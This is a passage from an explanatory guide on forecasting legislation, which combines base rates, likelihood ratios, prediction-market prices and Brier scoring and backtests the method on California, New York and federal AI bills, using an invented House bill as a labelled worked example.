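The prices would beat the base rate if both of the most heavily traded contracts paid out, but not if only the FISA one did. The 1.7% base rate is easy to beat because Polymarket picked bills that were already in the news, and at least two of them had passed a chamber. A harder test would compare each bill's price with the base rate for the stage it had reached in mid-May.

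The results won't show whether the prices were calibrated. If the bills' fates were independent, two or fewer contracts would pay out about 7% of the time under the first copy's probabilities, but only about 1% of the time under the second's. The same result would therefore look like mild bad luck or clear evidence of overpricing, depending on which copy someone had saved. A useful record would need to cover hundreds of bills, with the bid, the ask and the amount traded saved at fixed dates before each outcome.

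### Distant deadlines and thin trading

Low prices can overstate a bill's chances because traders must wait months to collect on a bet. Suppose everyone knows that a bill will fail, and a Yes share costs 3 cents with a year left before the deadline. Buying No for 97 cents earns 3 cents, a return of 3.1%. If a savings account pays 4%, nobody has a reason to make the trade, so the market can show a 3% chance for a bill that has none. At that interest rate, a bill with no chance of passing could still trade at up to about 3.8 cents a year before the deadline.

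*Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) examines whether it helps to pay traders interest while their money is tied up. Lost interest also matters less as the deadline approaches. On October 10, Polymarket gave the Clarity Act, a bill on cryptocurrency markets, a 5% chance of passing, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts the U.S. Clarity Act's odds of passage at just 5%* (2026). If that contract closes at the end of the year, lost interest at 4% would explain less than one of the five percentage points.

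In a market with little trading, an advocacy group could spend a few hundred dollars to raise the price of a bill's contract, then cite the higher probability to donors or reporters. Hall isn't very worried about manipulation, because other traders can profit by correcting a false price, as they did when someone pushed up Mitt Romney's chances on the Intrade exchange in 2012. (Hall discloses consulting income from a16z crypto, whose parent firm has invested in Kalshi.) Such corrections work for a presidential election, but few traders will bother to correct a price if they could win only $20.

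### Insiders

Some people who could trade on a bill can also decide what happens to it. Hall notes that election results are extremely hard for any one person to change. But a committee chair can buy No on a bill and never schedule a markup, and a senator can buy No and object to a quick vote. Aides, lobbyists and White House officials may learn days before the public that negotiators have put a bill's text into the defense act or taken it out.

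The Senate banned its members and staff from trading on prediction markets in 2026. A Senate rule can't bind House members, White House officials or lobbyists, and enforcement is harder on Polymarket, where traders can use anonymous accounts. In March, Fortune (2026) reported that Kalshi and Polymarket had updated their own insider-trading policies. *Kalshi's Clout in Washington Grows as New Regulatory Efforts Languish* (Alfred, 2026) reports that by September federal legislation had stalled, even for restrictions that the platforms supported.

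Insider trading is unfair to whoever takes the other side, but it can move a price toward the truth before the news is public, so these restrictions involve a tradeoff for forecasters. Fan and colleagues cite reports that six new accounts made about $1.2 million on the Iran strike, mostly by betting on the right date. But they found no group of accounts across hundreds of geopolitical contracts whose trades helped predict an event within days, once they took the current price into account. Following traders who look like insiders is therefore unlikely to help much.

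If the price of a bill's contract jumps without public news, the forecaster should first check how much money changed hands. A rise from 20% to 45% on $50,000 of trading, with a narrow gap between bid and ask, is a good reason to call a committee aide. The same rise with no trading, as with the AI-chip contract in May, only means that someone changed or withdrew an offer.

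## Building a forecast for one bill and updating it

A forecaster who has a base rate, a model's score and a market price must combine them into one probability and update it as news arrives. This section uses H.R. 900 as an example, the invented House bill that would require developers of large AI models to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Suppose it is June 1, 2028, and the House passed the bill in May. The chair of the Senate committee that received it has cosponsored the Senate companion bill. Several large AI developers are lobbying against the bill, and the White House has threatened a veto.

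### The event and the starting rate

The forecaster first writes down the question: by January 31, 2029, will a law from this Congress, under any bill number, contain the 72-hour duty and at least a third of the bill's other provisions? The deadline is a few weeks after the Congress ends on January 3, so a bill the president signs in January still counts.

The starting rate should match the stage the bill has reached. In each of the three Congresses that Volden and Wiseman studied, 28% of House-passed bills became law under their own bill numbers, so H.R. 900 starts at 28%. Another 7% to 12% became law inside other measures. The forecaster leaves those out for now, because starting at the combined 35–40% and then adding a route through the defense bill would count that route twice.

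### Estimating a likelihood ratio from counts

The next step is to adjust for what makes this bill different from the average House-passed bill. A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a signal favors success:

$$LR = \frac{P(\text{signal}\mid\text{success})}{P(\text{signal}\mid\text{failure})}$$

Multiplying the odds by this ratio, or adding its natural logarithm to the log-odds, gives the updated forecast. A ratio of 1 changes nothing.

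Sponsorship by the majority party is one signal with published data. Yano and colleagues found that in the 111th Congress, when Democrats held the majority, 14.5% of Democrats' House bills survived committee, compared with 8.1% of Republicans'. Combined with the overall totals, those rates imply roughly these counts.

| Sponsor's party | Survived committee | Died in committee |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 670 | 3,950 |
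| Minority | 158 | 1,793 |
| Total | 828 | 5,743 |

Majority members sponsored 81% of the survivors and 69% of the failures, so the likelihood ratio for a majority sponsor is 0.81/0.69, or about 1.2. This raises a bill's estimated chance of survival from the overall rate of 12.6% to 14.5%. The ratio for a minority sponsor is 0.6. In the 109th Congress, when Republicans had the majority, the same calculation gives a ratio of about 1.5 for a majority sponsor.

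A majority member's bill was 1.8 times as likely to survive as a minority member's, but the 12.6% rate already includes most of that advantage because majority members sponsored most of the bills behind it. Multiplying 12.6% by 1.8 to get 23% would therefore overstate the chances of a majority member's bill.

The sponsor's party no longer matters much for H.R. 900, because the ratio describes survival in a House committee and the bill has already passed the House. Every bill in the class had also made it through committee, so a majority sponsor is little reason to raise the 28%.

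### Signals that overlap

Multiplying several ratios together is correct only if the signals are independent among the successes and among the failures, which political signals rarely are. Yano and colleagues' model, for example, has separate features for a sponsor in the majority party, a sponsor on the committee, a majority member of the committee, and the committee's chair. A sponsor who chairs the committee has all four. Logistic regression can handle this overlap because it fits the weights together, dividing the chair's advantage among them. Measuring the four ratios separately and multiplying them would count much of that advantage four times.

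An invented set of 1,000 bills shows how large the error can be. Committees reported 100 of them.

| Signal | Reported bills with it | Other bills with it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair supports the bill | 40 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 4.0 |
| Committee held a hearing | 50 of 100 | 150 of 900 | 3.0 |
| Both | 32 of 100 | 60 of 900 | 4.8 |

Multiplying 4 by 3 gives a ratio of 12 and a 57% chance that the committee will report a bill with both signals. The true share is 32 of 92, or 35%. Chairs schedule hearings on bills they like, so a hearing adds little information once the forecaster knows that the chair supports the bill. The forecaster can correct for this by treating the two signals as one and counting how many bills with both were reported.

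Nobody has published counts for most of the signals on H.R. 900, so the forecaster has to estimate them. It helps to imagine 100 House-passed bills that became law on their own and 100 that didn't, then guess how many in each group had each signal. The guesses below are illustrative.

| Evidence on H.R. 900 | Of 100 that became law | Of 100 that did not | Ratio | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
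| Senate committee chair cosponsors the companion | 40 | 20 | 2.0 | +0.69 |
| A major industry opposes the bill | 15 | 30 | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| The White House threatens a veto | 2 | 8 | 0.25 | −1.39 |
| Industry opposition and a veto threat together | 1 | 5 | 0.2 | −1.61 |

The ratio for the chair is modest partly because committee chairs have lost influence. House chairs averaged 1.05 laws each in the 118th Congress, the lowest figure in data going back to 1973 (Volden and Wiseman 2025, *Highlights from the New 118th Congress Legislative Effectiveness Scores*).

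Industry lobbying may have prompted the veto threat, so the forecaster uses the last row instead of the two above it. The log-odds of 28% are −0.94. Adding 0.69 and subtracting 1.61 gives −1.86, or a 13.5% chance that H.R. 900 becomes law on its own. Counting the opposition and the veto threat separately would have given 9%.

### Adding the routes

H.R. 900's text could also become law as part of the annual defense bill or a year-end spending package. Thomas Kahn of American University explains in The Dispatch's *Why Can't the Senate Pass Popular Bills?* that bringing up an individual bill in the Senate invites amendments and delay, so attaching it to must-pass legislation is often easier.

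A sponsor's record helps show whether a bill could become law inside another measure. Representative Joaquin Castro introduced 30 bills in the 118th Congress. None became law on its own, but ten became law largely inside other measures, according to Volden and Wiseman. A bill's subject also affects its chances of being included. Senator John Cornyn had seven bills become law alone and twelve inside other laws. Nearly all of the twelve concerned the armed forces or national security, but only one of the seven did. The defense bill was the most common vehicle in that Congress. A bill about reporting AI incidents to the Commerce Department fits less naturally in a defense bill, unless its sponsors can present those incidents as a security problem.

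For each bill that could carry the text, the forecaster multiplies the probabilities of the steps needed for the text to become law. Suppose there is a 95% chance that Congress enacts a defense bill in time, a 35% chance that at least one chamber's version includes the text, and a 40% chance that the text then survives the final negotiations. The probability of enactment through the defense bill is then 13.3%. If the spending package has a 60% chance of passing in time and a 7% chance of containing the text if it does, the probability through that package is about 4%.

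These routes overlap, so adding 13.5%, 13.3% and 4% would be wrong. The forecaster should estimate each one for the cases in which the earlier routes have failed, and multiply the chances of failure:

$$P = 1-(1-0.135)(1-0.133)(1-0.04) = 0.28$$

| How the text becomes law | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | | 13.5% |
| In the defense bill, having failed alone | 0.865 × 0.133 | 11.5% |
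| In the spending package, having failed both other ways | 0.865 × 0.867 × 0.04 | 3.0% |
| Any route | | 28.0% |

Simple addition would have given 30.8%. The error grows with the probabilities, and three routes at 40% each would add up to 120%.

The later routes are hard to estimate because they matter only if the earlier ones fail, and whatever caused that failure may affect them too. If H.R. 900 stalls because AI developers persuade a few senators to block it, those senators will also try to remove it from the defense bill, so the estimated chance of surviving negotiations is only 40%. The veto threat matters less here, because a president is unlikely to veto the whole defense bill over one section. As a check, 72% of House-passed bills in the 117th Congress didn't become law alone, and 12% of all House-passed bills became law inside other measures, which is 17% of those that didn't become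 law alone. The estimates for H.R. 900 imply the same rate (14.5% out of 86.5%).

The companion bill doesn't need its own row if the Senate is likely to take up only one of the pair. Giving each bill a separate 13.5% chance would count the same scarce floor time twice.

### When nothing happens

A forecast with a deadline should fall as time passes without progress. The simplest way to lower it is with a constant hazard, which assumes that the bill has the same chance of becoming law in every month that it is still pending. If $p$ is the probability and $T$ the number of months left, the monthly hazard $h$ satisfies

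$$p = 1-e^{-hT}$$

With a 28% probability and seven months left, $h$ is 0.047 a month. If nothing has happened by early November, with two months left, the probability is 9%. By December 12 it is 3%.

Bills don't become law at a constant rate during a Congress. The Erdős Institute's *118th Congress Project* counted 64 laws by June 1, 2024, 17 months into that Congress. The count in early November was 106. According to the House of Representatives' *House Calendars, Final*, the president signed S. 91 on December 12 as law number 149. The final total was 274.

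| Period in the 118th Congress | New laws |
|---|---|
| January 2023 to May 2024 | 64 |
| June to early November 2024 | 42 |
| Early November to December 12 | 43 |
| After S. 91 | 125 |

Congress enacted more laws after S. 91 than in its first 22 months. The deadline causes some of this, since members drop objections and make trades when the alternative is starting again in January. In the post-election session, leaders also put together the packages that carry smaller bills. Events can also slow Congress down. In the University of Virginia's *Is Congress Getting Anything Done?*, Craig Volden links the low number of laws enacted in 2023 to House Republicans' fight over who would be Speaker.

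A better method uses the calendar of a past Congress. Let $F$ be the share of successes after the forecast date that would normally have come by now. If the bill is still pending, its probability is

$$p_{\text{now}} = \frac{p(1-F)}{1-pF}$$

Of the 210 laws enacted after June 1, 2024, 42 (20%) had come by early November and 85 (40%) by S. 91's signing.

| Date, if H.R. 900 has made no progress | Constant hazard | 118th Congress's calendar |
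|---|---|---|
| June 1 | 28% | 28% |
| Early November | 9% | 24% |
| December 12 | 3% | 19% |

The calendar column is too optimistic for a contested bill. S. 91, a bill to award a medal to diplomats, went to a Senate committee in January 2023 and had no further recorded action until the Senate passed it 20 months later. It could pass this way because almost nobody opposes such a medal. A bill with determined opponents needs several days of Senate floor time, and leaders have few to spare in December.

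The forecaster should therefore lower the probability of each route separately. By early November, if the Senate committee hasn't acted, the chance of H.R. 900 passing alone might be 3%. If neither chamber's defense bill contains the text, the chance of passage by that route might have fallen to 5%. The chance of passage in the spending package could still be 4%, because its negotiators have barely begun. The total is then 12%. If one chamber's defense bill had contained the text, a quiet autumn would have been almost no reason to lower the forecast, because negotiators normally settle the final version late in the year.

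Firm state deadlines, such as those in the Texas House, cause much sharper drops.

A well-kept forecast of this kind falls slightly on most days because most days bring no news. These small declines aren't evidence of bias, because they balance the occasional large jump, such as when a chamber adds the bill's text to its defense bill.

### Averaging with a model and a market

Before averaging, the forecaster has to convert every source's estimate to a probability of the same event. Suppose a vendor's model, after correction for the recent fall in enactment rates, gives H.R. 900 an 18% chance of being enacted under its own number. Replacing the 13.5% in the route calculation with 18% raises the probability that the text becomes law to 32%.

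Suppose a market contract on AI incident reporting trades at 30%, with a narrow bid-ask spread but only $8,000 traded. Political prices tend to sit too close to 50%, and correcting for this lowers the estimate to about 21%. The contract would also pay out if a rival bill with different wording became law. If rival bills account for one-seventh of the 21%, the probability for H.R. 900's text is 18%.

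The forecaster then averages the log-odds, with weights of 40% for the route estimate, 40% for the model and 20% for the market:

$$0.4(-0.94)+0.4(-0.75)+0.2(-1.52) = -0.98$$

This converts to 27%. If the errors of the sources are independent, the best weights are inversely proportional to the squares of their typical errors:

$$w_i = \frac{1/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j 1/\sigma_j^2}$$

The 40-40-20 split is right if the route estimate and the model have the same typical error and the market's is 1.4 times as large. That assumption suits a thinly traded market. If half a million dollars had been traded, it might be more sensible to give the market 60% and the other two 20% each, which would make the forecast 22%.

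The errors aren't really independent, because the model's 32% uses the forecaster's own estimates for the defense and spending bills. If those estimates are wrong, both numbers are wrong, which is a reason to give the market more than 20% of the weight. Nobody yet knows the typical errors for bills, so a forecaster starting out can reasonably use equal weights and change them after a few dozen outcomes.

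Forecasting research supports averaging forecasts, with some refinements. The best evidence comes from a US intelligence research agency's 2011–2015 tournament, in which several teams predicted world events. According to *Forecasting Tournaments*, the winning Good Judgment Project beat the simple average of the crowd through training, teamwork, selecting its best forecasters and tuning the formula that combined their answers. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) cite earlier work in which weighting forecasters by past accuracy helped polls beat prediction markets, and studies showing that a small group chosen for its record can do better than a larger, unselected one.

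### Recording and scoring

Each entry in the record needs a date, the probability, the estimate for each route and the reason for any change. In the example record for H.R. 900 below, the first forecast is for a new bill, and the later ones include the small downward shift from averaging.

| Date | News | Main change | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2027 | A House member introduces the bill | | 6% |
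| June 1, 2028 | The House has passed it | New starting rate | 27% |
| July 20 | A Senate committee puts the text in its defense bill | Defense route from 13% to 38% | 47% |
| September 30 | The Senate hasn't taken up H.R. 900 itself | Alone from 13.5% to 6% | 43% |
| December 7 | The final defense bill omits the text | Defense route to zero, alone to 1% | 5% |

The tournament calculated a Brier score for each day, carrying each forecast forward until the forecaster changed it. Scoring forecasts on H.R. 900 this way from June 1 to January 3 rewards people for being right early.

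| Ending | Forecaster who updates | Forecaster who stays at 27% |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiators drop the text, and it fails | 0.149 | 0.073 |
| Negotiators keep the text, and it becomes law | 0.317 | 0.533 |

The table's second ending includes a rise in the forecast to 95% on December 7. If the text fails, updating looks like a mistake, although the July increase was reasonable at the time. Given the 47% estimate in July, the expected score is about 0.23 with updating and 0.29 without. A single bill can't show which forecaster is better, so the score should cover all the bills that were forecast, with separate results for each stage.

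The forecaster can also use the record to replace guesses with counts. After recording 50 House-passed bills, the forecaster can check how many of those with a veto threat became law and correct the ratio of 0.25.

### Evidence on base rates and frequent updates

Atanasov and colleagues studied 515 of the tournament's forecasters on 481 questions. They measured each person's updating habits on half the questions and accuracy on the other half. An average untrained forecaster would have scored 0.18 on the 0-to-1 Brier scale (the researchers used a 0-to-2 scale, so their figure is twice as large). The table shows the predicted scores for people one standard deviation below and above average on each habit.

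| Habit | Low | Brier score | High | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different forecasts per question | 1.1 | 0.195 | 2.8 | 0.165 |
| Average size of an update | 10 points | 0.165 | 31 points | 0.195 |
| Share of forecasts that repeat the last one | 1% | 0.175 | 37% | 0.185 |

Forecasters who updated more often scored about 8% better than average, as did those who updated in smaller steps. The project called the best 2% of each season's forecasters superforecasters. They later made 5.1 forecasts per question, with an average change of 11 points, while the main sample made 2.0, with an average change of 20 points.

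Large updates are sometimes right. When negotiators drop a bill's text from the defense bill, for example, a fall of 38 points in one day is appropriate. People who made small updates did well mostly because their first forecasts were good and needed little correction. People who updated often started no better than others but finished more accurate. When the researchers recalculated everyone's final forecasts with updates 20–30% larger, the average Brier score improved by only 0.3%, so forecasters were already moving by about the right amount.

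The evidence for starting from base rates is less direct. The project randomly assigned about half of its forecasters to an hour of training in finding comparison classes and base rates, combining conflicting information, and updating forecasts. Atanasov and colleagues put the gain in accuracy at roughly 8–10% in each season. Researchers writing in Scientific American reported that trained forecasters also made smaller and more frequent updates, although the materials never told them to. Because the training taught all of these skills together, the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from base rates alone.

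AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* ranks 15 practices and traits by importance and strength of evidence. Making more predictions on the same question comes second, aggregating judgments tenth, and using base rates ("the outside view") twelfth. The ranking probably understates the value of base rates for legislation, which has far more past cases to draw on than most geopolitical questions. The project's questions were mainly about events outside the United States, and half closed within 81 days. No comparable experiment has tested these practices on bills.

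Forecasters who use an AI system to revise their estimates should test its updates too. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) introduces a benchmark that compares a model's revisions with those of a human crowd. Matching the crowd is useful, but both could be wrong, so forecasters should also score the system's forecasts against outcomes.

### Common errors

Forecasters can easily mistake news coverage for progress. Rogers found that the bills the American public followed most in 2025 almost never passed, apart from a few such as the Laken Riley Act. This mistake shows up in a forecaster's record as a probability that rises on a day when the bill's official history has no new entry. A front-page story can matter if it changes a committee chair's mind, but then the reason to record is the chair's decision. It is also a mistake to dismiss a bill because nobody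 is writing about it, since few reporters follow provisions like Castro's into the defense bill.

A forecaster who treats a vote in one chamber as near-passage will raise the forecast above 50% on the day of the vote. The Erdős Institute's counts imply that on June 1, 2024, 566 bills had passed only one chamber and another 17 had passed both without yet becoming law. After that date, 210 more laws followed. Even if all of them had come from those 583 bills, only 36% would have become law. Published summaries can encourage this mistake. For example, Ballotpedia's *An analysis of legislation in the 115th Congress* (2019) presents 758 passed resolutions as bills, and 443 of them as having become law.

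Forecasters also forget that chamber leaders control the calendar. They raise the forecast with each cosponsor, endorsement and poll, but leave the Speaker and the Senate majority leader out of their records. According to Yano and colleagues, nearly 90% of the bills that clear committee and reach debate survive the floor vote. But Volden and Wiseman found that about a quarter of House bills that get past committee die on the House floor, many presumably because leaders never schedule them. The Batten School advises anyone wondering what Congress will do to listen to what the leaders of each chamber are pushing. For H.R. 900, a statement from the Senate majority leader that the bill will get floor time in September should change the forecast more than twenty new cosponsors would.

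## Testing the method on AI bills from 2024 to 2026

A forecaster can test the procedure used for H.R. 900 by working out what forecasts it would have given for real AI bills while they were pending. The best-known cases are two California bills on advanced AI models (SB 1047 and SB 53), New York's RAISE Act, and several attempts in Congress to override state AI laws.

Famous bills are a poor sample for testing forecasts. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, his office pointed to 17 other generative AI bills he had signed in the previous 30 days. A forecaster who gave all 18 bills an 85% chance of becoming law would have had an average Brier score of 0.061, but a score of 0.72 on SB 1047 alone. People remember SB 1047 because of the veto, so a test built on memorable bills like it would make the 85% look much worse than it was, though using SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which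 governors signed, would make it look better.

A writer who knows a bill's outcome can also choose likelihood ratios that lead to it, so the calculations below reuse the ratios guessed for H.R. 900. The last ratio, originally for a committee chair, now applies to anyone who controls a bill's next step.

| Evidence | Ratio |
|---|---|
| A major industry opposes the bill | 0.5 |
| A major industry and the governor or president both oppose it | 0.2 |
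| Someone who controls the next step supports it | 2.0 |

Deciding when a ratio applies still takes judgment. Some of the starting rates also come from counts published after the bills had passed or failed, but this matters less because state rates are fairly stable.

### SB 1047 and SB 53

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered AI models that took more than a set amount of computing power and cost over $100 million to train. According to Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law*, developers would have had to notify the government when they trained such a model and be able to shut it down. The attorney general could have sued companies that released unsafe models.

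The Senate passed the bill 32–1 in May. Technology companies became more vocal after it cleared a privacy committee in June. In August the Assembly Appropriations Committee released it from the suspense file with amendments that removed a proposed new agency, and the legislature gave it final approval at the end of the month. By then nearly everyone with influence had taken a side, as *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211* observed, so another company's letter opposing the bill was no longer much reason to change a forecast.

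In February the procedure would have started with a 40% chance of enactment, the share of California bills that become law over a two-year session. Once the bill had passed the legislature, the main uncertainty was whether Governor Newsom would veto it. He had been vetoing about 15% of bills, which gives an 85% chance of enactment. Adjusting for industry opposition lowers this to 74%.

Traders thought a veto was much more likely than that. In a forum discussion from the time, *Why do people think there's a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto*, one comment argued that Newsom was more exposed to criticism than individual legislators and wanted to be president. Another accepted that 15% might be too low but asked for evidence other than the market price, which was sensible because a trader who copies the price adds no information to the market.

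Forecasters had better evidence from September 17, when Newsom said publicly that the bill could have a chilling effect, particularly on open-source AI. Three days later, Manifold's *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047* showed a 77% chance of a veto, 17% of a signature and 6% of neither. An unsigned bill becomes law in California, so the market's probability of enactment was 23%. The procedure would have given 53%. Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29.

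The market did better because 0.2 is far too weak a ratio for this evidence. A president who threatens to veto a bill in committee may never have to decide, or may accept a compromise, but Newsom was criticizing a finished bill that only he could sign or veto. Getting from 85% to the market's 23% takes a ratio of about 0.05.

SB 1047 also attracted far more betting than most bills. Struct's *Will California pass SB 1047 AI safety bill*, a page on the Polymarket contract, lists $554,000 of trading by 519 people. That is more than five times the total for all 14 of Polymarket's 2026 contracts on federal bills in mid-May. The contract stayed open after the veto in case the legislature overrode it, so its final price isn't a forecast of Newsom's decision.

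Metaculus has the same problem. Metaculus' *Will California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) displays a community forecast of 1% from 118 people, which was probably the figure after the veto. Its score is more informative. Metaculus gives a constant 50% forecast a score of 0 and complete confidence in the right answer a score of 100. For a forecast that gives the actual outcome a probability of $p$, the score is

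$$S = 100\,(1+\log_2 p)$$

The community scored 19.9, which corresponds to a $p$ of 57%. If the score covers the whole life of the question, from August 6 to September 30, the crowd did about as well as someone who forecast a 43% chance of the bill becoming law every day, which is much less impressive than the 1% shown on the page.

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025. At first it dealt mainly with whistleblower protections and a public computing cluster. In June, an expert group that Newsom had convened after the veto published its report on regulating advanced AI, and in July Wiener rewrote the bill to follow many of the report's recommendations. The new version required large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. Unlike SB 1047, it didn't require them to be able to shut their models down.

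The Senate had already passed the earlier version, and about 60% of California bills that pass their first chamber become law. Industry opposition to the rewritten bill lowers the estimate to 43%. The legislature passed it on September 13, a few days after Anthropic endorsed it. A forecaster could count the bill's link to Governor Newsom's expert group as support from the person who controlled the next step. The ratios of 0.5 for opposition and 2.0 for support would cancel out, leaving the estimate at 85%. A stricter forecaster would count only Newsom's endorsement of the bill itself as support, and would stay at 74%. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

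| Date | What had happened | Base rate alone | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Wiener introduced SB 1047 | 40% | 40% |
| August 29, 2024 | The legislature passed SB 1047 | 85% | 74% |
| September 20, 2024 | Newsom had criticized SB 1047 | 85% | 53% |
| January 2025 | Wiener introduced SB 53 | 40% | 40% |
| July 2025 | Wiener added duties for developers | 60% | 43% |
| September 13, 2025 | The legislature passed SB 53 | 85% | 85% |

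The veto message for SB 1047 would have been a poor guide to SB 53. According to the forum post *Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, Newsom objected that a law limited to large models could give "a false sense of security", because smaller models might be as dangerous, and that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings. SB 53 is also limited to the largest models and applies regardless of how they are used, so someone who took the message literally would have predicted a second veto. The bill's lighter duties and the expert group's backing were better evidence that Newsom would sign it.

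### The RAISE Act

New York legislators introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025. About 9% of New York bills become law, so a forecast would have started at 9%. Both chambers passed the bill by large margins on June 12. At that point, the procedure gives a 74% chance of enactment, using California's 15% veto rate in place of New York's and the 0.5 ratio for industry opposition.

The chance that the text would have no chapter amendments was much lower, at 28% if three in eight signed bills keep their text, as in the earlier illustration.

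By early December, Governor Hochul had proposed replacing much of the bill with language from SB 53. A governor who plans a veto has little reason to send back a draft, so the proposal made enactment more likely. If the forecaster counts it as support from the person who controls the next step, the chance of enactment rises to 85%. The chance that the June text survives falls to perhaps 3%.

| Date | What had happened | Becomes law | Becomes law with the text as passed |
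|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Legislators introduced the bill | 9% | 3% |
| June 12, 2025 | Both chambers passed it | 74% | 28% |
| Early December 2025 | Hochul proposed new language | 85% | 3% |
| Outcome | Hochul signed it on agreed amendments | Yes | No |

Hochul signed the bill later that month. The June version would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The agreement removed the ban, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and kept the requirement to report safety incidents within 72 hours. A company that treated the 85% as the chance of having to comply with the June version would have scored 0.72, compared with 0.001 for the 3% forecast for the text.

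On June 8, four days before the bill passed, bettors on Manifold gave only a 24% chance of a New York AI safety bill in 2025. The figure appeared in a list of related questions on the page for *Will California pass an AI safety bill*. It is unclear from the New York question's title whether the bill had to become law. If so, the 24% forecast scored 0.58, which is better than the 0.83 for the 9% base rate but still poor.

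The same list gave Texas's HB 1709, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, a 3% chance. The Texas session had ended six days earlier, so HB 1709 could no longer pass. But both chambers had passed HB 149, a much narrower bill with the same title, and the governor signed it two weeks after the forecast. Because the question named both the bill number and the short title, 3% was too high if it meant HB 1709 but far too low if it meant any bill with that title.

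Some questions about SB 1047 were written to avoid this problem. Manifold's *Will California AI regulation bill SB 1047 become law this session* would have resolved to yes for a "substantively similar" law, but not for one amended to do almost nothing. Manifold's *Will California AI bill (SB-1047) be signed into law* required the final text to include the shutdown duty, or "kill switch". Two similar questions about the RAISE Act would have shown whether traders expected Hochul to weaken the bill or veto it.

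### Federal attempts to preempt state laws

In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to H.R. 1, a budget bill containing most of President Trump's domestic agenda. The House passed the bill 215–214 on May 22. Senate Democrats could not filibuster it, but its provisions had to comply with the Byrd rule, which excludes anything whose effect on the budget is merely incidental.

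Suppose the forecaster gave the budget bill a 90% chance of becoming law, the ban a 50% chance of surviving the Byrd rule, and a 60% chance of surviving everything else in the Senate:

$$0.90\times0.50\times0.60 = 0.27$$

Senators rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money, and in late June the Senate parliamentarian allowed a version of that condition. That ruling doubles the estimate to 54%. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban.

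The 54% was too high given what forecasters could have known. Forty state attorneys general and several Republican senators had publicly objected, and with every Democrat opposed, four Republican votes were enough to remove the provision. A forecaster who had counted likely votes would have given the last step a probability well below 60%. But the ban had a better chance than the 99–1 margin suggests. Senator Marsha Blackburn had agreed to a five-year version with Senator Ted Cruz and withdrew her support only the evening before the vote. Once the ban was certain to lose, its remaining supporters had little reason to vote for it.

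House leaders tried again in November 2025 to preempt state AI laws, this time through the annual defense bill, and Trump publicly supported the idea. Neither chamber's version contained preemption. If the bill had a 95% chance of passing and negotiators had a 15% chance of adding preemption this late, the estimated chance of preemption becoming law would have been about 14%. Negotiators left it out in early December. Trump then signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't repeal a state law, but a forecast about whether those laws will stay in force should account for the lawsuits.

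The next major proposal came on June 4, 2026, from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the draft as one of a growing number of AI proposals in Congress. It would preempt only state laws on AI development, and only for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). The 2025 ban would have lasted ten years and covered far more laws.

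In return, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would have to be audited twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The 269-page draft also had sections that could attract votes for other reasons. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the draft would write existing federal AI programs into law, and GovTech notes that it would extend a 2015 law on sharing information about cyberattacks through fiscal 2035.

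A sponsor from each party usually helps a bill, but House Democrats rejected this draft within hours, according to Tech Times. Labor unions and consumer advocates objected to the freeze on state laws. A safety group told Roll Call that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A forecaster in June could have started from the roughly 3.4% of introduced bills whose text becomes law by any route. That rate was high for a draft that had not yet been introduced. Trahan's support and the opposition of most other Democrats roughly cancelled out, so 3% was a reasonable estimate of the draft's chance of becoming law during the rest of that Congress.

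Little happened over the following months. In September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) described a weak measure on electricity costs as the only AI legislation Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections. As of early December, the 119th Congress has only a few weeks left, so the chance that it will enact a three-year preemption law is around 1%. The defense bill is the main remaining route, and reports on its final negotiations have focused on AI chips.

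### Scores

The table shows each case's average Brier score for forecasts of enactment. "Base rate alone" uses the unadjusted rate for the stage the bill had reached. The text of 35–40% of House-passed bills becomes law, so the 2025 budget bill's rate is 37%, near the middle of that range. The rate for preemption in the defense bill is 3.4%.

| Case | Forecasts | Became law? | Procedure | Base rate alone |
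|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | 3 | No | 0.330 | 0.535 |
| SB 53 | 3 | Yes | 0.236 | 0.181 |
| RAISE Act | 3 | Yes | 0.306 | 0.291 |
| Preemption in the 2025 budget bill | 2 | No | 0.182 | 0.137 |
| Preemption in the 2025 defense bill | 1 | No | 0.020 | 0.001 |
| Average of the five cases | | | 0.215 | 0.229 |

The procedure had a slightly better average score, but it beat the base rate only on SB 1047. Without that bill, its average would be 0.186, worse than the base rate's 0.152. Forecasting 50% every time would have scored 0.25, so neither method did well.

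The adjustments mostly lowered the forecasts, because industry opposition was easy to see. This made the forecast more accurate for SB 1047, which was vetoed, but less accurate for SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which were signed despite the opposition. Industry opposition may be a weaker signal at the governor's desk than in committee. A bill that has passed both chambers has already survived most of the lobbying, so a ratio closer to 0.8 might be better at that stage, but three bills are too few to settle this.

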